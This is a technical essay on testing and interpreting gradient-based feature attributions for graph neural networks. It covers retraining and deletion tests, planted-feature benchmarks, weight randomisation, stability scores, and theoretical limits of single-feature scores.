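An experiment in the supplement to Rezaei and colleagues' paper shows how much the result depends on the new network. They used Grad-CAM to explain a GIN, then trained both a GIN and a GCN on the selected links. The GCN did considerably better, particularly with 30% of the links, even though the links were selected to explain a GIN.

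They also cite work by Hooker and colleagues (2019) on images, in which removing the features that gradients selected changed the network's output a lot, but those features did not generalise after retraining. These results are compatible because the first concerns what the existing network responds to, which is what faithfulness requires.

Retraining is also harder for node classification. Rezaei and colleagues classified whole graphs, so they could alter each graph separately. All the papers in Cora belong to one graph, and a word that doesn't affect the prediction for its own paper may affect the prediction for a neighbour. A retraining test has to use a single altered feature matrix for all these predictions, so it can't keep the best words for each prediction.

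### Planted features

Researchers who build the dataset themselves can know which features determine the class and check whether an explanation includes them. *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020) uses tasks whose correct explanations a program can compute, which avoids expensive and unreliable human judgement.

The network may not have learned the rule that generated the labels. In BA-2Motifs, for example, each graph contains either a ring of five nodes or a small house shape, and the task is to tell which. Rezaei and colleagues note that a network can do this by detecting only one of the shapes. If it detects houses and calls everything else a ring, a faithful explanation of a ring graph need not highlight the ring, but an explanation that leaves it out would be marked wrong when compared with the planted answer. Rezaei and colleagues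 added a third class with triangles to make this shortcut harder. PGExplainer, which trains a separate network to score links, had done well on the two-class version but did about as well as random scores on the three-class version.

This problem affects some of the best-known benchmarks. According to *Measuring What Matters*, BAGEL compares explanations with reference answers for some of its measures, and GraphXAI generates artificial graphs with planted explanations. Researchers can reduce the risk by checking, for example by deleting features, that the trained network uses the planted features and ignores any noise features. Matuszek and colleagues eliminated the risk by setting their networks' weights by hand.

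### Planted features in simulated ecological networks

The most detailed recent test of gradient scores for node features is in *Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers*, which studies networks that link plants with pollinating insects. Before analysing real data, Anakok, Barbillon and colleagues simulated networks in which they knew how each feature affected the number of links.

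In the simplest simulation, each network had 1,000 nodes of one kind and 100 of the other. Three features made links more likely, three made them less likely, and 50 were noise. The researchers trained a model with an encoder made of GCNs, then explained its average predicted link probability. They averaged each feature's scores over the nodes and repeated the whole procedure 30 times.

They compared SmoothGrad (which their tables call "Grad"), gradient times input, integrated gradients and GraphSVX, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on many masked inputs. They measured in several ways how often each method gave the correct sign. They also measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a real feature has a larger absolute score than a noise feature. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

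| Simulation | Measure | SmoothGrad | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | GraphSVX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One effect per feature | Correct sign, positive effects | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Correct sign, negative effects | 1.000 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | AUC | 0.879 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Same, with simulated field observations | Correct sign, positive effects | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
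| | Correct sign, negative effects | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.344 |
| | AUC | 0.155 | 0.799 | 0.795 | 0.805 |
| Field observations, effects differ across 83 plant groups | Correct sign, positive effects | 0.645 | 0.611 | 0.609 | 0.594 |
| | Correct sign, negative effects | 0.752 | 0.388 | 0.391 | 0.387 |
| | AUC | 0.451 | 0.511 | 0.501 | 0.501 |

The last three methods separated real features from noise almost perfectly in the first simulation but gave nearly every negative effect a positive sign. I think this is because the simulated features were random numbers centred on zero, so a feature with a negative effect is equivalent to a positive one with the sign of its values flipped. Flipping that sign also flips the sign of the derivative, so the product of the two stays the same. After averaging over nodes, gradient times input therefore can't distinguish positive effects from negative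 ones. Neither can integrated gradients from a zero baseline, or GraphSVX, which replaces masked features with their averages.

The table supports this explanation. If a method's signs are unrelated to the true effects, its two sign rates should add up to about 1. The sums range from 0.98 to 1.07 for the last three methods and from 1.40 to 2.00 for SmoothGrad.

The sign problem would not occur with Cora's word features. They are never negative, so for a word that is present, gradient times input always has the same sign as the gradient. The problem would occur with features standardised to a mean of zero, as measurements often are. Taking the sign from the average of the gradients themselves avoids it.

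SmoothGrad had the opposite weakness. Its AUC in the second simulation was 0.155, so noise features usually had larger scores than real ones. Anakok and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients and gradient times input to judge the size of an effect, and SmoothGrad to judge its direction. They found every method useless when effects differed across 83 plant groups and there were 50 noise features. This setting and a similar one with fewer noise features were the closest to their real data.

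These results suggest caution when averaging scores over many nodes, but they don't transfer directly to node classification because the output was one number for the whole network. A low AUC can also mean that the trained model did not learn the true effects.

### Randomising the weights

Another test replaces the trained weights with random ones and computes the scores again. If the scores reflect what the network learned, they should change, because the new weights are untrained. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) made this check well known for image networks. One can randomise all the layers at once, or randomise them one at a time, starting from the output, to find out which layers the scores depend on.

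Recomputing the scores after randomizing the model's weights takes little compute and can catch a method that only describes the data. A heat map that copies X stays exactly the same, as does a list of the most frequent words. But passing this test shows only that the scores depend on the weights. The layer-product score would pass, although it combines the weights incorrectly.

Two features of GCNs make the result easy to misread. The first is sparse input. Gradient times input gives every absent word a score of zero, whatever the weights. If a paper has 18 of Cora's 1,433 words and randomisation completely reverses their ranking, the absolute scores before and after would still have a rank correlation above 0.999. Nearly all of that correlation comes from the absent words scoring zero both times, so the comparison should include only the words that are present.

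The second is the graph itself, which stays the same when the weights change. Under the assumptions of Xu and colleagues' theorem, a node's expected share of the influence depends only on the links, so total scores for neighbours may hardly change after randomisation. The gradient would still be correct, since those neighbours also have the most influence in the random network, but the totals would be little help in showing what training added. Neither *Measuring What Matters* nor the ecological study includes this test.

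### Stability

An explanation that changes completely after a tiny change to the input is hard to use. Agarwal and colleagues derived upper bounds on how unstable several explanation methods for graph networks can be, along with bounds on unfaithfulness and unfairness.

But an unstable attribution can also be correct. The class B gradient jumps when v's second feature crosses 1/3 because the network's response changes there. A smoother method would get a better stability score here by hiding that change, so stability is only useful alongside a test of faithfulness.

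On Cora, even a "small change" may legitimately change the prediction, because the smallest realistic change is to add or remove one word or citation. A fair comparison would use only changes that leave the class probabilities nearly the same.

*Measuring What Matters* uses the word stability differently, to mean how closely a method's scores agree across two runs on the same input and the same network. It scales both sets of scores to length 1 and subtracts half the distance between them from 1. Gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients always get 1.00 because they involve no randomness. GNNExplainer got 0.97 for features in node classification.

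A stability score of 0 requires two explanations that are exact opposites, although the paper describes it as meaning completely random explanations. If a method gave every feature a random score between 0 and 1, two long lists of these scores would have a stability of about 0.65. The recommended minimum of 0.8 is therefore less strict than the paper's description suggests.

### What recent benchmarks found

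Most older comparisons tested links instead of features. In 2022, Li and colleagues tested three methods on citation networks. All three methods score links, and none is a plain gradient method. *Measuring What Matters*, published in July 2026, is more useful here because it scores features and links separately. It covers eight methods on two-layer GCNs and GATs, with 100 explained predictions for each task and dataset.

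Its measure of faithfulness is called pertinence. At each step of the replacement procedure, the program checks whether the scores' order has lowered the output more than a random order has. Pertinence is the share of steps where it has, averaged over at least 30 random orders. These are the averages for node classification on Cora, GitHub and the artificial BA-Shapes graph:

| Method | Feature pertinence | Replacements to change the prediction | Link pertinence |
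| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | 0.94 | 25.1 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 25.5 | 0.87 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 32.2 | 0.54 |
| LRP | 0.87 | 35.9 | 0.75 |
| Plain gradient | 0.61 | 50.3 | 0.68 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.61 | 66.8 | 0.84 |
| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 67.9 | 0.84 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 82.6 | 0.43 |

(The replacements in the third column are for features. Deconvolution is similar to guided backpropagation.)

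Gradient times input and integrated gradients also led on features in the other three tasks, although their pertinence fell to 0.78 and 0.77, respectively, when the task was to predict a number for each link. The benchmark paper recommends gradient times input as the default because integrated gradients takes about 100 times as long for little gain. Their similar scores are expected, since the two methods are identical for logits in a GCN without biases.

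The gap between gradient times input and the plain gradient is harder to interpret. On Cora, all the words present in a paper have the same input value, so both methods rank them in the same order, apart from any difference in how they treat signs. The main difference is that the plain gradient also ranks absent words. Replacing an absent word often changes nothing, so this difference may explain much of the gap.

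The random control has the same weakness. If the target and the reference paper each have 18 words, they differ in at most 36 of 1,433 entries, so a random replacement in the target's row changes something at most about 2.5% of the time. Replacing a neighbour feature has an effect more often because the program replaces it in all the neighbours at once. Even so, a method could probably beat this control by listing the target's words in any order. A pertinence of 0.94 is therefore less impressive than it would be against random orders of those words.

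Ties instead push the results down, because the program counts it as a failure when the two orders lower the output equally. A method that is no better than random can therefore score below 0.5. Outside researchers can't easily recompute the results with different controls because the code is proprietary.

*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, from May 2026, reports less favourable results for link gradients. It trained eight kinds of graph model on eight node classification datasets, scored the links by their gradients, and compared removing the top 10% with removing random links. The gradient scores consistently beat random choice for only a few of the models. The explanation method was always the same, so the differences came from the models.

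### Why the rankings disagree

In 2025, *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* concluded that comparisons of explanation methods had given mixed results and that it was still unclear which methods were best. The newer benchmarks have not settled this. GraphMask did best in Li and colleagues' tests on citation networks, but *Measuring What Matters* advises against using it.

Part of the reason may be that the tests score different things. GraphMask can keep a link in one layer and drop it in another, and Li and colleagues credit its success to this. *Measuring What Matters* needs a single score for each link, which loses the differences between layers. It also tests how the links are ranked, whereas GraphMask learns which set to keep.

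Converting scores from one form to another can also affect the ranking. Rezaei and colleagues give each link the average of the Grad-CAM scores of its two nodes. *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021) splits each bond's score equally between its two atoms. A poor result after such a conversion may be due to the conversion rather than the original method. A test of links therefore can't show which method is best for words. Guided backpropagation, for example, ranks near the top of the table for links and near the bottom for features.

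How well a method performs also depends on the task. *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity* (2021) reran the benchmark of Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues, with 80 trials for each combination. Methods related to Grad-CAM did poorly when the network predicted a number instead of a class. The original study had found the same, with integrated gradients slightly ahead on that task. The 2021 paper attributes the poor results to how the task was constructed.

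Rankings can also change with the network and the number of features kept. PGExplainer found both shapes in BA-2Motifs when it explained a GCN but missed one of them for a GIN. Rezaei and colleagues also found cases where one method beat another at one percentage of links but lost to it at a different one. They conclude that retraining can't provide a general ranking and recommend running the test on the network, dataset and percentage of interest. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 methods on eight kinds of network because earlier benchmarks had not examined why some networks are easier to explain than others.

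### A minimal fair test for node features

For word features like Cora's, a fair test needs little computation. The following version avoids most of the faults above.

1. Choose a set of test papers and record the class c that the network predicts for each one. Use this class throughout, for every method, even if the prediction later changes.
2. List the words present in the target paper and in every paper within the network's reach. All the methods must rank the same list of paper and word pairs.
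3. Delete the top one, two, five and ten entries for one target at a time, restoring the data before moving on to the next target. Measure the change in the log-odds of class c, not in its probability.
4. Repeat the test, replacing each deleted word with a random word that the paper lacks. This keeps the word count the same, so rows still add up to 1 after Kipf and Welling's scaling. If deletion and replacement rank the methods differently, neither ranking is safe.
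5. Train the network from at least five random seeds. Average over the papers for each seed first, then compare the seeds, because predictions from the same network are not independent.

The test needs three controls. The first is a random order of the same entries, repeated at least 30 times. The second ranks words by how much more common they are in class c than in other classes, using only the training papers. *GRAFT* correctly argues that a frequency list can't show what a particular network uses, but if a method can't beat the list, the test provides no evidence that its scores add anything. The third is the plain gradient of the log-odds, restricted to the words that are present. With 0-or-1 features, this equals gradient times input.

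The two-node network has only two entries to rank. Gradient times input for the log-odds of class B gives v's feature a score of 10 and u's feature a score of −4.5. Deleting v's feature first lowers the log-odds by 6.5. Deleting a feature chosen at random lowers them by 1 on average, because half the time the deleted feature is u's and the log-odds rise by 4.5. The method therefore beats the random control by 5.5, although it overestimates the effect of v's feature.

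For small deletions, one can also compare the scores with the correct answer. If 13 papers are within reach and each has 18 words, there are 234 entries, so deleting each in turn takes 234 forward passes. This gives the exact effect of every single deletion and shows how far the best method is from a perfect ranking. It becomes impractical for larger sets, since 234 entries already form 27,261 pairs.

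## What gradient scores cannot show about a model's reasoning

A ranking of words can do well in a deletion test and still mislead people about how the network reached its prediction. Gradients cause some of this problem, but much of it would affect any method that gives each feature a single number.

### Small changes and deletions

With the other features fixed, v's class B logit in the two-node network is

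z = ReLU(9x − 3),

where x is v's second feature. This is why deleting the feature lowers the logit by only 6, although the gradient predicts a fall of 9. The gradient can also miss an effect entirely. At x = 0.3 it is zero, but raising x to 0.4 would raise the logit by 0.6.

The gradient only describes changes small enough to leave every ReLU in the same state. In a two-layer GCN, a program can check this condition exactly, because the values before the only ReLU are a linear function of the features. If deleting a word switches no hidden unit at the target or its direct neighbours, the gradient gives the true effect on the logit. Otherwise, computing the effect takes one more forward pass.

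In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) state that, within a small enough distance of the input, the gradient is always enough to distinguish models whose output barely changes from models whose output changes more than twice as much. As printed, the proposition uses one distance for a whole class of models. That can't work for ReLU networks in general, because for any distance one picks, some network's output will be flat at the input and start to rise just inside that distance. The proposition holds if the distance can depend on the model.

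Word features have a further problem, which is that the data may not determine the slope at all. Consider three functions of one word:

- x
- 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5)
- 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x)

All three functions equal 0 when the word is absent and 1 when it is present, so they make the same prediction for every possible paper. Yet their slopes at x = 1 are 1, 2 and 0. Kipf and Welling's scaling reduces this problem because a word's value then varies with the length of the paper, and the training data include values between 0 and 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives all three a score of 1.

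### Words that occur together

Suppose the two-node network has a third feature that always equals the second. The hidden layer then receives the sum of the two features' weights, and any split that adds up to (1, 3) gives the same predictions:

| Weights of the second feature | Weights of its copy | Class B gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 3) | (0, 0) | 9 and 0 |
| (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | 4.5 and 4.5 |
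| (1, 5) | (0, −2) | 15 and −6 |

Each pair of gradients is correct for its own network. But someone who saw only the 0 would conclude that the copy is uninformative, while someone who saw only the −6 would take it as evidence against class B.

How a model splits weight between two identical features depends on training. Both features get the same weight updates, so plain gradient descent preserves the difference between their random starting weights. A penalty on squared weights pulls the two weights towards equality.

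The gradients add up to 9 in every row, so summing them over the group avoids the problem when the words always occur together. In Cora, words overlap only partly. Most reinforcement-learning papers contain both "reinforcement" and "learning", but many don't, and somebody has to decide which words form a group. Linked papers also tend to share a topic, so a network can get much the same information from a paper's own words or from its neighbours' words.

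### Words that act together

A single score per word can't show whether two words work as a pair. Here are three rules for two words that are both present, each giving an output of 1:

| Rule | Gradient | Integrated gradients from zero | Effect of deleting one word | Effect of deleting both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both words needed: ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | −1 | −1 |
| Either word enough: 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −1 |
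| Independent effects: (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | −1 |

The gradient differs across the three rules, but for the second one it suggests that neither word matters. Integrated gradients gives the same scores for all three, as does any other method whose scores add up to the change in output and are equal for interchangeable features.

Differentiating twice doesn't help, because a ReLU network is linear between its corners and its second derivatives there are zero. A more reliable way is to compare four forward passes:

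interaction = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither).

This gives 1, −1 and 0 for the three rules. For u's first feature and v's second feature in the two-node network, the class B logits are 6, 0, 9 and 0, so the interaction is −3. A paper with 18 words has 153 pairs, and testing them all takes 172 forward passes. The number of passes grows quickly for groups of three or more words. The walk scores of Schnake and colleagues show how a word's effect travels between nodes, but each walk starts from one node's features, so they don't measure this kind of interaction either.

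*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It contrasts this with the result of Bilodeau and colleagues, which requires functions with several linear pieces. The paper also has a positive result for scores given to groups of features instead of single ones. A group score would be correct for all three rules in the table, since deleting both words always lowers the output by 1, but it wouldn't show which rule the network uses.

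### Dividing credit between words and links

In the two-node network, u's first feature affects v's logit only because the nodes are linked. Feature attribution holds the graph fixed, so it assigns no score to the link. Scoring the links separately divides the same logit again, this time among the links.

Lu, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *GOAt*, divide it once, between features and links together. The method works in four steps.

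1. Write the output as a sum of products, one for each path from an input feature to the output. A product contains one feature value, one link weight per layer, a factor for each ReLU on the path (1 if open, 0 if closed) and the network's own weights.
2. Divide each product equally among the feature, the link weights and the ReLU factors. The network's weights get nothing, because they are constants.
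3. Divide each ReLU's share equally among the nonzero features of its node and the link weights near that node.
4. Add up the shares of each feature and link.

A product falls to zero if any of its factors does, which is the argument for giving the factors equal shares. In the paper's example, an output of 10 requires three links, and removing any one of them reduces the output to zero, so each link gets 10/3.

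In the two-node network, every product contains one feature, two link weights and one ReLU, so the class B logit of 6 splits into 1.5 for features, 3 for links and 1.5 for ReLUs. If each ReLU passes its share to its node's one active feature and the two link weights in that node's row of Â, the final scores are −0.5 for u's first feature, 2.5 for v's second feature and 4 for the links. Scaling X and Â together gives the same totals of 2 for features and 4 for links.

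GOAt is closely related to gradient methods, although Lu and colleagues present it as an alternative to them. The sum of all the products that contain a variable equals that variable's gradient times its value. In a network without biases, the scores before step 3 are therefore gradient times input, divided by the number of variables in each product. Here they are (−3, 9) divided by 4. Only the treatment of ReLUs changes the relative scores.

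That treatment is the weakest part. Node u's second hidden unit is active because v's second feature adds 1.5 to its input, while u's own first feature subtracts 0.5. The rule credits u's feature for the activation and gives v's feature no credit, even though u's feature lowers the unit's input. The paper acknowledges that this step is approximate.

Equal division also assumes that each factor can switch on or off without changing the others. This is reasonable for a word and a link weight, but a ReLU's state depends on the words and links. According to the paper's proof, this dependence becomes negligible in a graph with many nodes, because most of the terms that determine a ReLU's state don't involve a given variable. But the proof counts every possible pair of nodes as a potential link. In Cora, a first-layer ReLU at a paper with three links depends on only four rows of X, however many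 other papers the graph contains.

The split between words and links depends mostly on the architecture, as it does when X and Â are scaled together. With three graph convolutional layers and a two-layer classifier, each full product has one feature, three link weights and four ReLUs, so the feature's direct share is one eighth.

The experiments don't test this division of credit, because for GCNs Lu and colleagues treat the features as constants and assign all of it to links. GOAt had higher fidelity than six other methods on three graph classification datasets, but none of the six was gradient times input or integrated gradients. Those two would be the most useful comparison because they are so similar to GOAt.

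### Adding the same function to every logit

The main assumption in Srinivas and Fleuret's softmax objection is that the network can compute the function added to every logit. A GCN can do this with two extra hidden units. Because s = ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s), these units can add any weighted sum of the word features, mixed over the graph, to all the logits. One could therefore give any word in the target paper any score without changing the probabilities.

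The objection rules out interpreting the gradient of a single logit, but it doesn't affect differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret go further and advise against using logit gradients for interpretation. They also recommend judging deletion tests by changes in probability or accuracy, since a change in one logit is ambiguous in the same way.

An argument in their appendix also applies to the loss. Adding a small, rapid sine wave, ε sin(mx), changes the loss by at most ε but can change its slope by as much as εm. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, two almost identical losses can have slopes that differ by 10. A small GCN can change slope only a limited number of times. For a paper with three links, a two-layer network with 16 hidden columns can do so at most 64 times along any straight line in the input. But one abrupt change near the input is enough to make the slope misleading, as in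 the example of the three functions of one word.

In one of their experiments, they ranked pixels by the gradients of four image classifiers, then replaced the lowest-ranked pixels in the inputs to one of the four, a standard network. Gradients from two of the other classifiers, which had extra terms in their training loss, identified unimportant pixels better than the standard network's own gradients did. A ranking can therefore do well in a deletion test because it reflects what is informative in the data, even if it comes from a different model than the one being tested.

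### Gradients that highlight the wrong part of an input

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested whether inputs with larger absolute gradients matter more to a prediction. They made a dataset, BlockMNIST, whose images each have two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a pattern unrelated to the class. The digit is at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

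The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged, so they clearly relied on the digit. However, their gradients highlighted both the digit and the pattern. When the researchers put the digit at the top of every image, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

In feature leakage, the gradient for one image also highlights places where other images have their informative features. The gradient is accurate in a sense, since a digit-like mark in the other block could well change the output. But sensitivity to a possible change doesn't show that the model relies on what is already there.

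They also prove that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the problem. Each input consists of d blocks. One of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random, contains the signal, and everything else is slight noise. They show that at least one network with a single infinitely wide hidden layer separates the two classes by the largest possible margin and has a gradient that is equally large in all d/2 blocks that can carry the signal, and zero in the rest.

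This setting partly matches a GCN. On a graph without links, a two-layer GCN with biases is a network with one hidden layer, applied to each node separately. But Kipf and Welling's network has 16 hidden units, they don't train it to maximize the margin, and the theorem doesn't cover mixing between nodes. The data are a better match, because different words can indicate the same class in different Cora papers. The raw gradient for one paper is therefore likely to highlight informative words that occur only in other papers.

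Gradient times input gives absent words a score of zero, since their input values are zero. In a noise-free version of the theorem's data, it identifies exactly the block that contains the signal. It may not help with BlockMNIST, because the uninformative pattern there also has nonzero pixels.

Shah and colleagues also retrained networks on only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels. When fewer than 40% of the pixels were kept, standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet were more accurate with the lowest-ranked pixels. Gradients ranked pixels much better for networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the input. Retraining mostly tests the data, so the BlockMNIST experiment is stronger evidence about what an existing model uses. None of the experiments involved graphs.

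### The same scores for opposite behaviour

Bilodeau and colleagues' result applies to methods that are both complete and linear. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over many combinations of the others.

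The idea is easy to see with one feature. Compare these two functions at x = 1, with a baseline of 0:

f(x) = x, and g(x) = 4x − 6 × ReLU(x − 0.5).

Both f and g rise from 0 to 1 overall, so a complete method gives x a score of 1 in both cases. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −2, so increasing x slightly raises f and lowers g, a difference the score doesn't show.

The theorem generalises this to any case where a user must decide from the attribution score alone which of two behaviours a model has near some input, such as rising or falling. Each behaviour has a worst-case probability of a correct decision, which is the probability for the model with that behaviour that the user is least likely to judge correctly. The two worst-case probabilities add up to at most 1, and a coin flip already achieves that. The proof shows that for any local behaviour and any score, some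 model has both.

There are two assumptions:

- The feature can take a range of values near the input, and the baseline lies outside that range. The researchers say that discrete features with more than a few values would also work.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere.

Cora's 0-or-1 word features don't satisfy the first. The second fails for the logits of a GCN without biases. With an all-zero baseline, integrated gradients equals gradient times input for these logits, so the sign of a present word's score correctly predicts the direction of a small change. The assumption also requires models whose output near the input depends on only one feature. In the two-node network, no choice of weights makes v's logit depend on v's second feature but not on u's, because the logit depends only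 on the average of the two.

So the theorem doesn't strictly apply to many GCNs, but the failure it describes can still happen in a GCN with biases. If x is the average of one feature over the two nodes, two hidden units are enough to compute g. Integrated gradients then gives each node's feature 0.5 under both functions, although increasing the feature raises the logit under f and lowers it under g. A similar problem occurs when word features are 0 or 1, because the three rules for word pairs get identical scores but respond differently to a deletion.

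The theorem considers only the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also examine a very simple family of models, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the slope at x = 1 in 25% to 50% of these models.

They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether scores could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

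This seems to conflict with *Measuring What Matters*, where integrated gradients did much better than plain gradients at ranking features in graph networks, but the tasks are different. That benchmark replaced features with values from another class, while these experiments covered changes of up to 10% of a feature's range. A plain gradient is better suited to the second task.

The proposed remedy is to run the model many times with altered inputs. For a model whose output can't change faster than its input, the remedy's formula implies that five runs give a 92% chance of detecting that a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%. Checking ten features jointly takes about 20,000 runs. Words in Cora are much easier to check because each is either present or absent, so one forward pass gives the exact effect of deleting a word that is present.

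### Sensitivity, reliance and causes

People often say that a feature "matters" without saying which of three claims they mean:

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The output is sensitive to the feature | Raising u's absent second feature to 0.01 would raise v's class B logit by 0.09 | The gradient |
| The model relies on the feature | Deleting v's second feature moves v from class B to class A | An intervention on the input |
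| The feature causes the label | Being near a sick person causes an infection | Evidence about the world |

A gradient is enough to show that a prediction is sensitive to small changes in one input when everything else is fixed, but not that the prediction relies on that input. For example, u's second feature can have a nonzero gradient, but the prediction can't rely on the feature's presence because u doesn't have it. Gradients can also be zero for inputs the model needs. This happens when either of two words is enough for the prediction, so that both gradients are zero although the model needs at least one of the words.

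To show that a model relies on a feature, one has to remove or replace that feature and run the model again. The result depends on the replacement, and a sensible replacement can be hard to find in a graph. Baldassarre and Azizpour point out that changing one pixel hardly affects what an image shows, while replacing an atom can produce a different molecule or an impossible one. They suggest using domain knowledge to choose changes that keep the graph meaningful.

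Even a perfect intervention on a model's input cannot show what causes the label. Removing "reinforcement" from a paper's abstract may change the predicted class, but the paper is still about reinforcement learning. A feature could cause the label, result from it, or share a cause with it, and the same trained network could fit the data in each case. An explanation method uses only the network and its inputs, so it would return the same scores in all three cases.

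In the infection experiment, the researchers could compare explanations with the true causes because they had written the rule themselves. With real data, scores can at most suggest what to investigate. For example, the protein SHBG had a high score in the diabetes study by Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, but biological experiments or studies designed to identify causes would be needed to find out whether changing someone's SHBG would affect their diabetes.

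### What happens between input and output

A feature score also leaves out the steps between input and output. Any two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients. This helps when the question is what the output depends on, but it means that gradients can't show which procedure a network follows. For example, the two equivalent networks that Sundararajan and colleagues used to test LRP get identical integrated gradients, although one computes the output in a single step and the other first checks whether x₁ exceeds 1.

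The gradient also treats the states of the ReLUs as fixed and doesn't show what caused them. In the two-node network, u's first feature has a class B gradient of −3 only because v's second feature keeps the second hidden unit active. Without v's second feature, this gradient would be zero, but the scores of −3 and 9 don't show that dependence.

Stopping the backward pass at the hidden layer can reveal more. For v's class B logit, the derivatives there are (0, 3) at both nodes, so the logit depends only on the second hidden unit. Setting that unit to zero at both nodes lowers the logit from 6 to 0, and setting the first unit to zero changes nothing, which confirms the dependence. Baldassarre and Azizpour similarly propose combining explanations from several steps of message passing, so that important links show up even when they have no features.

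Scores for hidden units are harder to interpret than scores for words. Each hidden unit in Kipf and Welling's network is a weighted mixture of 1,433 word features from a paper and its neighbours, and retraining can produce different units that give similar predictions. Setting a unit to zero shows whether the output depends on it, but not what it represents. Showing that a unit detects papers about probabilistic methods, for example, would require checking how it responds to papers on that subject and on others.
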